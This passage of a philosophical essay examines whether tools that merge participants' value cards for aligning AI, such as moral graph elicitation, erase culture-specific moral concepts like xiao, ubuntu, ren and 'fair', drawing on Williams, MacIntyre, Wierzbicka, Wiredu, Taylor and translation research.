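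Two values can be different answers to the same question, as in one of Nussbaum's own examples. Aristotle admired greatness of soul, which involves a high view of one's own worth, while Christian humility requires people to consider themselves small. Nussbaum regards these as rival specifications of a single virtue, the proper attitude to one's own worth. A tool that merged every pair of values belonging to the same virtue in her sense would put greatness of soul and humility on one card. She wants people to debate such specifications and reject the worse ones, which requires keeping them apart. *Friendship as a Non-Relative Virtue*, a later article, does this for friendship, comparing Aristotle's account with a contemporary one and criticising his.

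Another of Nussbaum's examples fits merging better. Friends in England and ancient Athens had different customs for visiting one another, but a general account of friendship that mentions mutual benefit, enjoyment and a shared conception of the good could cover both. If offerings to dead parents are like visiting customs, a general card about honouring parents might cover xiao without losing much. But Nussbaum says that only some local specifications of a virtue are optional, and that others may be the only legitimate form of it in their context. If ritual helps to create the affection between parent and child, as it does on one reading of the Confucians, it looks more like the second kind.

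She concedes to relativists that more than one account of a virtue may survive the debate, and that culture shapes even experiences such as fear and desire, so they don't provide a language-neutral foundation. But she still sees considerable overlap, enough for modern readers to be moved by Sophocles' *Antigone* despite its unfamiliar conceptions of death and womanhood. She also leaves partly open an objection, inspired by Marx, that some virtues presuppose institutions a society could do without, as generosity in Aristotle's sense presupposes private property. If a value depends on an institution that other societies lack, they may have no equivalent to merge it with.

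Nussbaum also notes that the name of a virtue can rule out some views of what it requires. Aristotle calls the virtue concerned with anger "mildness of temper", which excludes the view that the right response to an insult is fierce. She prefers a term that is neutral between the competing views. A canonical card is unlikely to be that neutral, because its wording comes from the interview with whoever described the value first.

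Defenders can find evidence of actual agreement in Walzer's *Thick and Thin* (1994), which begins with television footage of a 1989 march in Prague. Some marchers carried signs that read simply "Truth" or "Justice". Walzer knew little of their culture, but he understood the signs at once and felt he could have carried them himself. He thinks that by "justice" the marchers meant equal enforcement of the law and an end to arbitrary arrests and to the party elite's privileges. He calls this a thin meaning. When the same people later designed a health care system, they would draw on thicker meanings from their own history and wouldn't expect the rest of the world to adopt the result.

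This supports merging for some purposes. A list of things that no AI system should help a government do could have one entry against torture, even if its supporters gave very different reasons why torture is wrong. Walzer expects the moral minimum to consist mostly of such prohibitions, against murder, deceit, torture, oppression and tyranny.

But Walzer argues that morality is thick from the beginning, not a thin core to which people add local detail. Its thin meanings stand out only on special occasions, such as a confrontation with tyranny. He also argues that no one can write the minimum down in neutral terms. Americans and Europeans would express it in the language of rights, which belongs to their own thick morality. Philosophers who hope for a neutral version want a "moral Esperanto", but Walzer points out that Esperanto is itself much closer to European languages than to others.

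Walzer's account also creates a difficulty for moral graph elicitation. He observes that thick moral ideas bring complexity and disagreement. Klingefjord and colleagues made their cards detailed because they think broadly supported principles are often too vague to guide a model. If Walzer is right, the cards specific enough to be useful are also the ones that people from different traditions are least likely to share. For example, nearly everyone approves of respecting parents, but they may not attend to the same things when doing it.

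### What the 95% figure measures

Whether a merge is right is partly an empirical question. After the trial, Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants the results of deduplication, and 95% felt that their merged value represented them well. The researchers thought they could raise this to 99% with further adjustments.

If all of the roughly 485 people with a card answered, about 24 were dissatisfied. About 85 people had written the card that became canonical, so they had little reason to be dissatisfied. Even if all the dissatisfied people were among the other 400, 94% of those given someone else's card were satisfied with it. This is good evidence that the tool didn't routinely give people cards they didn't recognise.

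However, participants can feel represented by a card without considering it equivalent to their own. Someone who practises xiao could sincerely approve a card about respecting parents, even if it omits mourning and sacrifice. But someone who values respect and has never made an offering would probably object to a card that included attending to offerings. Participants are therefore more likely to notice what a merge adds to their value than what it removes, and replacing a culture-specific concept with a more general one mostly removes content.

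Omissions are even harder to notice because matched participants don't see their own card beside the canonical one. They have to remember what they said in the interview, and the median participant completed the whole process in 15 minutes.

A high average can also hide errors that affect only a small group. Suppose five participants had described values from a tradition that nobody else in the trial shared, and the tool had wrongly merged all five. Even if all five had complained, they would have been only about 1% of the sample, and the overall figure could still have been 95%. The researchers also did not choose their American participants to be representative by religion, ethnicity or first language. The trial therefore doesn't show how often participants described values without a close English equivalent, or how the tool handled those values.

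Other results from the trial are also favourable but don't isolate the effect of merging. For comparison, the researchers ran two 300-person Polis conversations, one of them about the same abortion question. Moral graph elicitation scored higher on every relevant question about legitimacy. But its participants also had a personal interview and read stories about other people's values, and either could explain why they felt better represented.

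### How "Religious Adherence" lost its religion

The interview behind the "Religious Adherence" card shows how a participant's check can fail. The participant first said that the Christian girl considering an abortion should do what Jesus would want. They said that life is sacred to God, the baby has a soul, and an abortion would be murder. When the chatbot asked about personal experience, the participant recalled a time in college when they thought they were pregnant. They would have had an abortion then, but their faith had since matured and they had changed their mind. They now tried to consider other people's feelings and looked to the Bible for guidance.

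The card that appeared, "Religious Adherence", listed four things for ChatGPT to attend to:

- situations where the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions
- feelings of loyalty and blessing when following religious principles
- actions that align with the user's religious beliefs
- consequences of not adhering to those beliefs

Jesus, the Bible, the baby and the sacredness of life are missing from the card. Yet the participant's first response was "Yes exactly", and their only objection was that the card also covered people of other faiths. This is what one would expect if people notice additions more readily than omissions.

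The chatbot replied that the card was specific to the participant's own values and wouldn't guide conversations with all users. That is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the exercise, because under one of the training methods that Klingefjord and colleagues propose, the highest-ranking value for a given context would shape the model's answers no matter who contributed it. The participant refused again, and gave qualified consent only after the chatbot narrowed the question to their own conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot thanked them for submitting their value, and the transcript ends without a revised card.

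Merging may have had nothing to do with this. The chatbot introduced the card as an attempt to capture what the participant had shared, which suggests a model had just written it. If so, the detail disappeared in drafting, before any merge, and better matching couldn't have restored it. But the transcript doesn't show whether the card was new or an existing canonical one. If it was canonical, the match may have caused the loss.

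The card then moved further from what the participant had said. In the moral graph it belonged to a branch about religion, where participants judged another card to be wiser: "Faith-anchored personal growth", which is about a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of personal conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues count this as a success because they want to get past ideology, by which they mean statements that aim to justify one social or political order over another. Some of the participant's statements may fit that definition. But the conviction that life is sacred also looks like the kind of non-instrumental concern the method is supposed to collect, and following one's conscience can be very different from doing what Jesus would want.

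The researchers add that people whose value ranked lower endorsed the winning value over their own in 89% of cases. But elsewhere they say that this figure comes from showing participants their value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and asking whether it had ended up in a fair position. Someone can think a result is fair without preferring the winner, as people who lose elections often do.

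### The defenders' best reply

A defender could answer that the graph can record the missing restriction in its contexts, since every edge applies to a particular one. The girl in this scenario is a Christian, and the participant has nothing to object to as long as the card guides answers only to Christians. This would work if the contexts were precise enough, but a language model writes them as short phrases, such as "When advising someone in distress", which would also cover a distressed Muslim. The researchers also want cards to generalise to new situations, which makes it more important for the restriction to appear on the card itself.

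A separate step gives better evidence that participants weren't simply being polite. The tool showed each person six cards and asked which would be wise to apply in their chosen scenario. It drew these from popular and recent cards, picking the ones whose embeddings were closest to the person's own value. Participants selected only about 38% of the cards they saw, so they were evidently willing to turn down even cards that the tool rated as relatively close to their own. That makes the 95% more impressive, although choosing wise values from a list is a different task from saying whether one card represents you.

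Defenders can also point out that mistakes can be corrected. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, anyone auditing the graph can trace a winning value back to what individual participants said. If the tool also keeps every custom card, researchers could show the participants who wrote two merged cards both versions side by side and ask whether they would accept either one. They could also delete an item from some pairs to find out how often people notice. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest a different improvement, using participants' approval to adjust the embeddings. That could make matters worse if people tend to approve cards that leave something out, because the adjusted embeddings would treat more omissions as harmless.

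I think the best reply is that a rare value the tool keeps separate may attract so few readers that it never gains an edge, and then it has no influence on the model. If the tool instead merges xiao with respect for parents, the people who named xiao at least add their support to caring for living parents. Some of them might prefer that to an accurate card that has no influence. But they can choose only if the tool shows them both cards and what the merged one omits.

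## The case against: some moral concepts have no synonym in another tradition

Critics of merging claim that some moral concepts have no synonym in another tradition's language, so a tool that swaps one for its nearest neighbour changes what the person said. They can still accept most of what defenders of merging say. They don't have to claim that people from different traditions can't understand one another, which Davidson's argument makes hard to defend. Bernard Williams, Alasdair MacIntyre, Anna Wierzbicka and Kwasi Wiredu each give reasons for the critics' claim, though none of them was writing about software.

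Missing synonyms are often harmless. English has no everyday word for the German *übermorgen*, but the phrase "the day after tomorrow" means the same thing. A merge does harm if, in some realistic situation, someone who follows the original concept would act or judge differently from someone who follows the replacement. This can be called the different-guidance test.

The situation has to be realistic, because almost any two values call for different actions in some contrived case. It should also be one that the list of values is meant to cover. Merging xiao with respect for parents might do little damage in a chatbot that only helps people look after elderly parents, but if the chatbot also advises on funerals, it would give some users the wrong advice. This test allows more merging than the first criterion in moral graph elicitation, which keeps two cards apart whenever people following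 them would attend to different things, even if they always acted the same way.

### Why a list of features may not capture a concept

The philosophical case starts with thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. Walzer used "thick" for moralities rich in local history, but *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (Williams, 1985) uses it for single concepts such as coward, lie, brutality and gratitude. Whether these concepts apply depends on the facts, and people who have learned the word "coward" can often agree on whether it fits a new case. They also guide action, because the fact that an act would be cowardly is usually a reason not to do it.

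One theory, prescriptivism, splits such a concept into a neutral description and a separate element of approval or disapproval. If that were right, merging would be fairly easy, because a tool could compare only the descriptions. Williams objects that there may be no neutral description that picks out the same cases. How people apply a concept to new cases depends on why they care about it, and an outsider who ignored that might not be able to follow how they use it.

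Cowardice, for example, can't be identified just by looking for people who run away, hide or keep quiet in the face of danger. An officer who retreats to save a platoon isn't a coward, while a bully who picks only on weaker children may be one without running from anything. Sorting these cases correctly requires knowing what people hold against cowards.

A values card lists things to attend to, so two cards could match line by line even though the people who wrote them would apply them differently to a new situation. The difference would appear only in such situations, and Klingefjord and colleagues want their cards to work there.

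One objection is that people, including anthropologists, do learn the concepts of other traditions. Williams agrees that an insightful observer can understand a community's concept, and even predict its use, without sharing the community's values, but the observer has to grasp the concept's point in imagination.

He compares this with a school whose members call one of its buildings "Weeds", a name that by convention only they may use. An outsider can't properly say "Robertson is at Weeds", but can report that Smith said so and that what Smith said is true. The outsider also has another name for the building, whereas for a thick concept there may be only a phrase like "what they call xiao". An English anthropologist who can predict when a Chinese village will praise someone's xiao has learned a new concept, but she hasn't found an English synonym for it.

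Williams also gives a reason to be wary of resolving differences by moving to a more general term. The facts don't guide the use of very general concepts such as "right" in the way they guide "coward". More people may therefore agree on a more general card but have less idea of when it applies.

Joining two cards with "and" may not always work either. He points out that a surface may look one colour to one kind of observer and a different colour to another. Each observer can know what colour it is, but there is no further knowledge that it is both. If some moral concepts are like this, a card that combined two of them might describe a value that nobody could hold.

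He says it is very plausible that some concepts work this way, though he doesn't prove that any particular one does. His argument needs little more than the possibility. The harm done by a merge has to be shown case by case.

### Two names for one town

MacIntyre's argument concerns whole languages. In his 1985 address "Relativism, Power and Philosophy" (quoted at length in Corfield's 2006 *More about MacIntyre*), he imagines someone in Ireland in 1700 who is at home among both the native Irish and the English settlers. The Irish call one place Doire Colmcille, St Columba's oak grove, as they have since 546. The English call it Londonderry, a name for a seventeenth-century settlement, and nobody can use that name without presupposing that the settlement is legitimate.

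A mapmaker would give both names the same coordinates, and software that compared what the names refer to would treat them as duplicates. But the English settlers think they are acquiring land that belonged to nobody, while the Irish think the settlers are seizing common land, which can never become private property. If both sides were asked whether a settler may fence off a field, "respect for what belongs to people" would lead the English to say yes and the Irish to say no.

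In the chapter "Tradition and Translation" of *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre argues that a tradition's terms lose content when they are translated into the international languages of modern life, such as present-day English. People use these languages without relying on any one set of authoritative texts or shared beliefs, so they can translate almost anything into them. The reader learns that certain people held certain beliefs, but not what made those beliefs compelling, and the translation reads so smoothly that the reader doesn't notice the loss.

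He too accepts that outsiders can learn, but he distinguishes two ways of knowing a language. One is to match sentences with sentences, as a phrase book does. The other is to acquire a "second first language", as a child does, or an anthropologist who lives among its speakers for years. People with this second kind of knowledge can use an expression in a new way that native speakers will accept. They are also best placed to say which parts of one language have no counterpart in the other.

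MacIntyre credits Thomas Aquinas with finding ways to express both Aristotle's and Augustine's philosophy within a single scheme. For MacIntyre, then, "untranslatable" describes two languages at a given time, and skilled speakers can sometimes make translation possible.

In his own example, a few sentences of ordinary English are enough to explain why an Irish speaker in 1700 might refuse to say "Londonderry", but they don't provide a way to settle the dispute. Corfield makes a similar point about mathematics, where set theory can express both ancient Chinese and Euclidean results and confirm that a proof is correct, but can't show that the result was worth proving. A general English card could likewise describe both views of the land without helping anyone decide whether to put up the fence.

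### English "fair" is a local word too

MacIntyre describes modern languages as relatively free of presuppositions. If English were neutral in this way, translating a concept into it might make the concept vaguer but wouldn't add anything. In *English*, the linguist Wierzbicka (2006) argues that translation does add something, because everyday English words such as "right", "wrong", "reasonable" and "fair" carry local values.

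Wierzbicka maintains that no other language has an equivalent of the English word "fair", and German speakers have borrowed it. In a large collection of spoken British English, "fair" appears 101 times per million words and "just" 33 times. On her analysis, someone who says "that's not fair" assumes that people who do things together recognise certain limits, because exceeding them would be bad for the others, and is protesting that somebody has exceeded them.

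Fairness is different from both equality and justice. An only child can call her father strict but fair, although she has no siblings for him to treat equally. A king in a traditional society could be just, which involves standing above other people and righting the wrongs done to them, but he wouldn't normally be called fair, because he and his subjects weren't engaged in anything together.

Human translators have merged these concepts too. The psychologist Jean Piaget asked French-speaking children for examples of what was *pas juste*, and their answers included lying, stealing and breaking things. His English translator usually rendered *juste* as "fair", so English readers could easily think that Piaget had studied children's ideas of fairness. In the Bible, the Prodigal Son tells his father that he is no longer worthy to be called his son, but in a children's version he says that it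 "isn't fair" for him to be his son any more.

Wierzbicka also retells a story that works well as a different-guidance test. Ann, an Aboriginal Australian woman, has a sick daughter and needs food on a Saturday afternoon, when the shop is closed. She asks Janet, the storekeeper's wife, to open it. Janet is a "sister" to her, and they often visit each other. Janet refuses, because everybody has been told to shop in the morning and others would want the same favour. She gives Ann some of her own bread instead. Ann thinks Janet isn't being a good sister.

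Wierzbicka concludes from this story that Ann's culture has no concept of fairness and Janet's has no concept of obligations based on kinship, but one story can't show that much. Ann may understand the rule and think that a sister's need outweighs it, and many Anglo-Australians feel obliged to help their relatives. Even if both women had both concepts, a merge could still do harm. If Ann told an interviewer that she valued being a good sister, and the tool matched this to a card about treating everyone fairly, a chatbot guided by that card would take Janet's side.

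Language Log's *No word for fair?* recounts how the economist Bart Wilson took up the claim about "fair" and James Surowiecki of *The New Yorker* replied that people can care about fairness without having a word for it. This is a good answer to any claim that only English speakers can object to unfair treatment, but it doesn't make "fair" a synonym of *juste*.

Wierzbicka's own method also limits what she can claim. She explains "that's not fair" in about a dozen short lines, using words such as "people", "do", "know" and "bad" that she believes have counterparts in every language. If she is right, people everywhere could understand the concept, though they would need a paragraph to express it instead of a word. Her bilingual daughters borrowed the English word, saying "to nie fair" in the middle of Polish conversations. She understood the remark and found it hurtful.

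If MacIntyre is right, a concept becomes thinner and gives less guidance when a tool works in English. If she is right, the concept may instead give someone else's guidance, as in Ann's case. The second error is probably harder to notice, because the resulting card is still specific and sounds like common sense to an English speaker.

### Thinking a claim through in Akan

Kwasi Wiredu, a Ghanaian philosopher whose first language was Akan, worried about what happens when people do philosophy in a language they learned at school. He advised them to take a claim that seems sensible in English, think it through in their own language and see whether it still makes sense. According to Critical South, he once ended a talk by appealing to African philosophers to learn to think in their own languages.

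Wiredu's best-known example is truth. Osha, in *Kwasi Wiredu and the Problems of Conceptual Decolonization*, quotes his observation that Akan has no single word for it. Akan speakers can say that something "is so". Some philosophers writing in English hold that a statement is true if it corresponds to a fact. Wiredu argued that, in Akan, this means little more than that something is so if it is so. Much of this theory's apparent depth comes from English having separate words for truth and fact.

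Wiredu lists more than forty concepts that don't translate between English and Akan, including morality, justice, freedom, responsibility, punishment and community. Words like these might appear in the title of a values card. Akan speakers still have moral ideas, and Wiredu thought that all human societies need an impartial concern for other people's interests. He also thought that a concept can be understood even if it can't be translated, and he spent much of his career explaining Akan ideas in English.

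His programme of conceptual decolonisation had a historical motive. In a passage that the Diversity Reading List quotes, he says that colonialism imposed foreign categories on African thought through language, religion and politics. But the argument about language doesn't depend on this history. The University of Hildesheim (2025) reports one speaker's view that African philosophers would have asked how to philosophise in their own languages even without colonisation.

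The method could be used to check a merge. In the American trial of moral graph elicitation, people said whether an English card represented them. An Akan speaker could first restate the card in Akan and work out what living by it would mean, then decide whether it represented them. But if two English cards, one about fairness and one about justice, meant the same thing when restated in Akan, that would be a reason to merge them for Akan speakers, or at least to ask whether the English distinction matters to the people the list is for.

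### Ubuntu compared with compassion and community

*Ubuntu* comes from the Nguni languages of southern Africa, which include Zulu and Xhosa, and literally means something like "humanness". People often explain it with the saying that a person is a person through other persons. English writers tend to gloss it as compassion or community.

In *Toward an African Moral Theory* (2007), Thaddeus Metz, an American-born philosopher working in South Africa, tried to state ubuntu as a principle precise enough to compare with Western theories. On his reconstruction, an action is right to the extent that it promotes harmony between people, and full harmony requires both shared identity and solidarity. People share an identity when they think of themselves as "we" and take part in common projects. They show solidarity when they care how one another's lives go and act for one another's sake.

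Suppose a man has moved to Johannesburg and done well. He pays school fees and medical bills for his relatives in the village, and he is upset when one of them is in trouble. But he never goes home for funerals, and he has decided on his own to sell the family house. He asks a chatbot whether he is doing enough for his family.

If the chatbot is guided by compassion, it will probably praise his generosity and perhaps suggest sending more to whoever is suffering most. On Metz's account of ubuntu, more money wouldn't solve the problem, because the man shows solidarity with his relatives but no longer shares a life with them. He should go to the next funeral, and he should talk to the others before he sells the house.

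"Community" fails as a synonym in a different situation. Suppose everybody on a street agrees to drive out a foreign shopkeeper. The neighbours have a strong sense of "we", and a card about listening to the community and keeping it together might support them. On Metz's account they act wrongly, because they treat the shopkeeper with ill will and divide themselves from him.

A tool could combine the two glosses into "compassion and community". This would be better, but it leaves out that the man in Johannesburg should have both with the same people. He could show compassion for his relatives, find his community in a city football club, and still satisfy the combined phrase.

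Not everyone accepts Metz's reconstruction. Mogobe Ramose, who had written about ubuntu for years, objected that the search for a single basic principle imposed a Western demand on African thought. Other philosophers think ubuntu is fundamentally about becoming a fuller person yourself. Metz has since revised his principle to require that people respect one another's capacity for such relationships. In *The End of Ubuntu* (2013), Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argue that the idea suited small traditional communities and that political elites have revived it for their own purposes.

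These disputes matter more for the shopkeeper's case than for that of the man in Johannesburg. The advice to him doesn't depend on Metz's principle, since he has just as much reason to go home if he can become a fuller person only through other people. Critics who say that ubuntu belongs to village life would hardly deny that it involves going to funerals. In the shopkeeper's case, though, if some people who use the word think it covers only their own group, "community" may be quite an accurate gloss of what they mean. The evidence against merging ubuntu with compassion is therefore stronger than the evidence against merging it with community.

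### Ren and the third year of mourning

*Ren* is the central virtue of the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius. Translators often render it as "benevolence", with good reason. When a disciple asks about *ren*, Confucius replies that it is to love people. Mencius, a later Confucian, traces it to the alarm and compassion anyone would feel on seeing a child about to fall into a well.

Other passages fit less well. Confucius also tells a disciple that ren is restraining oneself and returning to ritual, and says only a person with ren can really love or hate others. James Legge translated ren as "benevolence" in some places and "perfect virtue" in others. Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont chose "authoritative conduct" in their 1998 translation.

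One conversation provides a clear test. Custom required three years of mourning for a parent, without fine food, music or comfortable lodgings. The disciple Zai Wo suggests that one year should be enough, because ritual and music will decay if people neglect them for longer. Confucius asks whether he would feel at ease eating good rice and wearing fine clothes after a year. Zai Wo says he would. Confucius tells him to go ahead, but once Zai Wo has left, he says that Zai Wo lacks ren. He adds that children spend their first three years in their parents' arms, and wonders whether Zai Wo had three years of love from his.

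Someone guided by benevolence would find it hard to see the fault. The dead parent doesn't benefit from a second year of plain food, at least on most modern views, while other people might benefit if the son returned to his work and music. Zai Wo could be kind to everyone he knew, but he lacks a lasting grief and a sense that the custom gives it proper form. If a musician asked whether to start performing again fourteen months after his mother's death, benevolence would favour performing, while ren, as Confucius uses it here, would favour waiting.

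### Which ren?

Ancient China also provides the best objection to this case. Mozi, who lived after Confucius and criticised his followers, argued that lavish funerals and long mourning were contrary to ren because they impoverished people, kept them from their work and reduced the number of births. He used the same word as the Confucians to reach the opposite conclusion. In his argument, "benevolence" is a roughly accurate translation of ren.

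If a tradition disagrees with itself to this extent, there may seem to be no single meaning for a tool to protect. Wiredu's work also suggests this. According to Africa Is Country's *Kwasi Wiredu’s golden rule* (2022), he recognised that disagreement within a culture helps to form what later looks like a shared oral tradition, and his close study of Akan ideas tended to unsettle them. Williams imagines a society that never questions its own concepts, but only to simplify the argument, and he stresses that many real traditional societies do question theirs.

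The objection works against a single official card for ren, written by experts and given to every Chinese participant. It would be odd to tell a follower of Mozi that he had misunderstood his own value. Many people in China today admire ren without expecting anyone to mourn for three years, and *renci*, an everyday word that contains it, means kind-hearted. A card about benevolence might be exactly right for them.

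But the objection doesn't justify merging all of them into that card. If Confucius and Mozi had each been interviewed, the different-guidance test would have put their values on separate cards even though they used the same word. Disagreement within a tradition is a reason to make more distinctions, based on the values people describe instead of the languages they speak. English speakers differ in the same way, since some who say "fair" mean equal shares, while others mean keeping to the rules.

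### The version that survives

The strongest version of this claim, that some moral concepts can't be expressed in English at all, is false, or at least these cases don't support it. The explanations of ren, ubuntu and xiao here are all in English. They are incomplete, but they are good enough to predict some of the advice that people guided by each concept would give. A tool could easily store explanations of this length.

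The objection still holds when a tool substitutes one concept for another. Some moral concepts differ from their nearest English equivalents in what they require people to do, and they differ in situations that matter greatly to the people who use them, such as a death in the family. Even if a paragraph could explain the difference, a tool that replaces the concept with its equivalent and drops the explanation gives those people advice they would have reason to reject.

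This position is fairly modest. It allows a merge whenever two descriptions lead to the same advice in the situations the list covers, whichever languages they come from. It doesn't establish how common the harmful cases are, since philosophers choose their examples for contrast. It also can't settle anything about an entry that consists only of the word "ubuntu", because someone would have to ask the person who wrote it what they would say to the man in Johannesburg.

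## The middle position: link related concepts but keep them separate

Defenders of merging want support for related values to add up, while critics don't want one value to replace another. A tool could try to satisfy both groups by keeping xiao and respect for parents as separate entries and recording how they relate. The link might include a note that people who practise xiao also respect their parents, but many people respect their parents without making offerings to them after they die.

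### Comparing two ways of life in terms that belong to neither

Writing such a record in one tradition's words may make the other tradition look like a defective version of the first. In *Understanding and ethnocentricity*, the philosopher Charles Taylor (2012) discusses this problem in the social sciences and asks whether a social scientist may set aside people's own account of what they are doing.

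One of Taylor's examples is a tribe that dances during a drought. The anthropologist James Frazer saw magic as mistaken technology, which would make the dance a failed attempt to produce rain. A more sympathetic observer might say that the dancers are only expressing what matters to them in hard times. Taylor suggests both readings are wrong because they separate controlling the world from expressing its meaning, which the dancers may never have done.

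Taylor also rejects the view, which he finds in the philosopher Peter Winch, that we should explain each society only in its own terms, because we could then never discover that a society was confused about anything. His alternative is "a language of perspicuous contrast", which describes both ways of life as possible responses to something that people in both societies face. Hayashi, in *Hermeneutics and the Possibility of Cross-Cultural Understanding*, lists Taylor's examples of these "human constants": birth, death, marriage, drought and plenty.

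A parent's death is an obvious constant for comparing xiao with respect for parents. Under xiao, children's duties to a parent continue after the death, while under respect for parents they mostly end there. This comparison treats offerings as part of xiao rather than an optional addition to a normal kind of respect. It may also show English speakers that their own value has an end point, which they had never needed to mention. Taylor would welcome this. Rothfork's study notes on the essay, *Questions & Answers #4*, quote Taylor's view that understanding other societies "ought to alter our self-understanding".

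Hayashi agrees that the constants provide a starting point, though an observer can identify a drought more easily than a marriage. But he doubts that they are enough. Taylor draws on Hans-Georg Gadamer's work on how readers come to understand old texts. Those readers inherit a long history of earlier interpretations, which guides them towards agreement. Two cultures that have only just met have no such history, so if they can't agree on what a practice means, all they can do under Taylor's method is keep talking. Hayashi suggests that a long history of trade, war or migration between them might serve the same purpose.

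Treating the Chinese concept xiao and "filial piety" as synonyms changed the English concept. *Translation and conceptual change* describes how English writers increasingly equated the two. "Filial piety" had referred to a natural and universal impulse, with Christian associations. As its link with xiao strengthened in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, it took on more negative connotations and joined a small group of terms that supposedly explained every difference between the British and the Chinese.

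### Explaining a concept in very simple words

Wierzbicka (1997) provides a vocabulary for these comparisons, which Taylor doesn't. *Understanding Cultures through Their Key Words* quotes John Locke's observation that very few moral words correspond exactly to their dictionary translations in other languages. One of Wierzbicka's examples is the Russian adjective *poshlyi*. Russian dictionaries define it as spiritually and morally base, but an Oxford dictionary translates it as "vulgar", "commonplace" or "banal", which convey little of the condemnation.

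Her remedy is a short explanation, which she calls an explication, like the one she gave for "fair". According to Griffith University's *Natural Semantic Metalanguage (NSM)*, explications use a core vocabulary of semantic primes, which are basic meanings that people can express in every language. There are currently 65, including "people", "good" and "want". The linguist Yuko Asano-Cavanagh used them in an explication of *kawaii*, a Japanese word close to "cute". It appears in NSM Approach's *Browsing results for Japonic* and includes "when people see this thing, they can't not feel something very good". This is awkward English, but it avoids words as culturally specific as "cute".

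Cliff Goddard, who developed the method with Wierzbicka, published an explication of xiao in 2018, according to NSM Approach's *(T) Chinese*. The explication below is invented but imitates the style. The words "mother" and "father" aren't primes, though Wierzbicka thinks that they, like primes, have counterparts in every language.

- My mother and father did many good things for me when I was small.
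- Because of this, I want to do good things for them.
- I can't not do some of these things after they die.

The first two lines would also describe respect for parents, so a reader can see that the third makes the difference. *Ethnopragmatics* dismisses single-word glosses, such as "harmony" for the Japanese *wa*, as hopelessly inadequate, and even three lines are a clear improvement. They still leave out ritual, however, because the completeness of an explication depends on what its writer decides to include.

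Linguists dispute whether the primes are universal. In *"Semantic Primitives", fifty years later*, Wierzbicka recalls that the list grew radically once her colleagues applied it to languages such as Ewe, Chinese and Arrernte. The early list was therefore too short, though this doesn't show that anything on it was wrong. David Nash and David Wilkins challenge the primes more directly in "Where we PART from NSM", a chapter on how speakers of Warlpiri, an Aboriginal Australian language, express the idea of a part. It appears in *Meaning, Life and Culture* (Bromhead and Ye 2020), a collection in Wierzbicka's honour. Wilkins was one of those who had earlier tried the method on Arrernte.

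A consultation could use explications without settling this dispute. If its participants speak Chinese, Akan and English, the words in the explications need counterparts only in those three languages, and the participants can say whether those counterparts exist.

### Keeping the Chinese term and several translations

Do, Le-Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Graphilosophy*, built a system that keeps related concepts apart. It is a knowledge graph of the Four Books, the Confucian texts that include the *Analects* and the *Mencius*, and is meant for Vietnamese readers. The graph stores items such as words, sentences and comments as points, and the relations between them as labelled links. It uses an edition by the scholar Ly Minh Tuan, with 2,222 sentences in Classical Chinese, their Vietnamese pronunciation and a modern translation. The graph has 16,468 points and 71,249 links of 18 types.

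When modern Vietnamese has no adequate word for a concept, the graph keeps the Chinese term, links it to a broader category, and adds several Vietnamese translations and Ly's commentary. For example, it links ren to the category "virtue". One translation, *nhân*, has Buddhist connotations that Confucius's word lacked, so the commentary explains ren as the totality of all virtues to keep readers from relying on the translation.

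*Nhân* is also how Vietnamese speakers pronounce the Chinese word for a person. Do and colleagues report that the system distinguished the two in 98% of cases, or 2,178 of 2,222 sentences. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the words have different Chinese characters, so software that reads the Chinese text can tell them apart by spelling. The 2,222 sentences are also the entire collection, and many presumably contain neither word. Moreover, benevolence and a person are far apart in meaning, unlike xiao and respect for parents. The system did worse with a single character that can mean either joy or music, sometimes confusing the two when a sentence gave little context.

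Software creates some of the links automatically, including "similar to" links based on embeddings. It proposes others for people to check. For instance, it suggests linking a comment to a passage if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.75, and people review a tenth of these suggestions. The researchers assigned the rest by hand, sorting 23 core concepts into categories. They put filial piety under social relations, so a reader who browsed only the virtues would miss it.

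Even this project did some merging. To reduce redundancy, the researchers combined related entries and removed duplicates, which cut the dictionary from 5,344 entries to 2,788.

Six graduate students tried the system for about 45 minutes each, on tasks such as tracing ren from the *Analects* to the *Mencius*. Four were positive about what they learned, but only three about how easy it was to use, and some found the display "messy" or "overwhelming" when it showed many links. Six people are too few to establish much, but one would expect clutter from a tool that keeps everything. The researchers acknowledge that relying on Ly favours a Vietnamese tradition of interpretation over Korean and Japanese ones. The design could include more commentators, but adding them would make the display busier.

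### What to add when one translation isn't enough

*Translating the Untranslatable* (Bremerman, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) identifies 13 types of difficulty in translating sentences, which fall into linguistic, figurative and cultural groups, and pairs them with six strategies a translator can use. The Spanish word *sobremesa*, for the time people spend talking at the table after a meal, shows how the strategies differ.

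| Strategy | What the translator does | Result for "a long *sobremesa*" |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | Keeps the original word | "a long sobremesa" |
| Calque | Translates its parts literally | "a long over-table" |
| Adaptation | Substitutes something familiar | "a long after-dinner chat" |
| Paraphrase | Restates the meaning plainly | "a long meal discussion" |
| Options | Offers several renderings | "after-dinner conversation/afternoon/meal time" |
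| Annotation | Adds an explanation | "a long sobremesa", plus a note on the custom |

The language model GPT-4o wrote 100 sentences of each type in Spanish and 100 in Japanese. It then translated every sentence into English seven times, once with each strategy and once without instructions, for a total of 18,200 translations. Experts checked a tenth of the original sentences and accepted about 95% of those as genuine examples of their type.

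Bilingual judges then ranked the seven translations of a sample. On average, they ranked annotation highest and borrowing lowest. Offering options did best where English is less specific than the original, as with the Chinese words for different kinds of uncle. The judges ranked annotation higher when they imagined a textbook and lower when they imagined a film. Their agreement was moderate, at about 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

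This suggests that in a list of values, an entry headed only "Xiao" would put many readers off, and a short explanation beside the word would help. The judges often complained that translations with foreign words felt incomplete or incorrect. However, none of the 13 types is specifically about moral concepts, and the judges already knew both languages. Someone who has never heard of xiao can't tell what a smooth translation leaves out, and might prefer it for that reason.

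A tool would also have to identify which entries need a note. Bremerman and colleagues gave a model 230 Spanish sentences, 130 of them hard to translate, and asked it to identify the hard ones. It was right 70.4% of the time without examples and 76.1% with 13 examples. Labelling every sentence as hard would have been right 57% of the time. Newer models may do better, but at this accuracy a tool would often leave out a note that readers needed.

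### A values record with typed links

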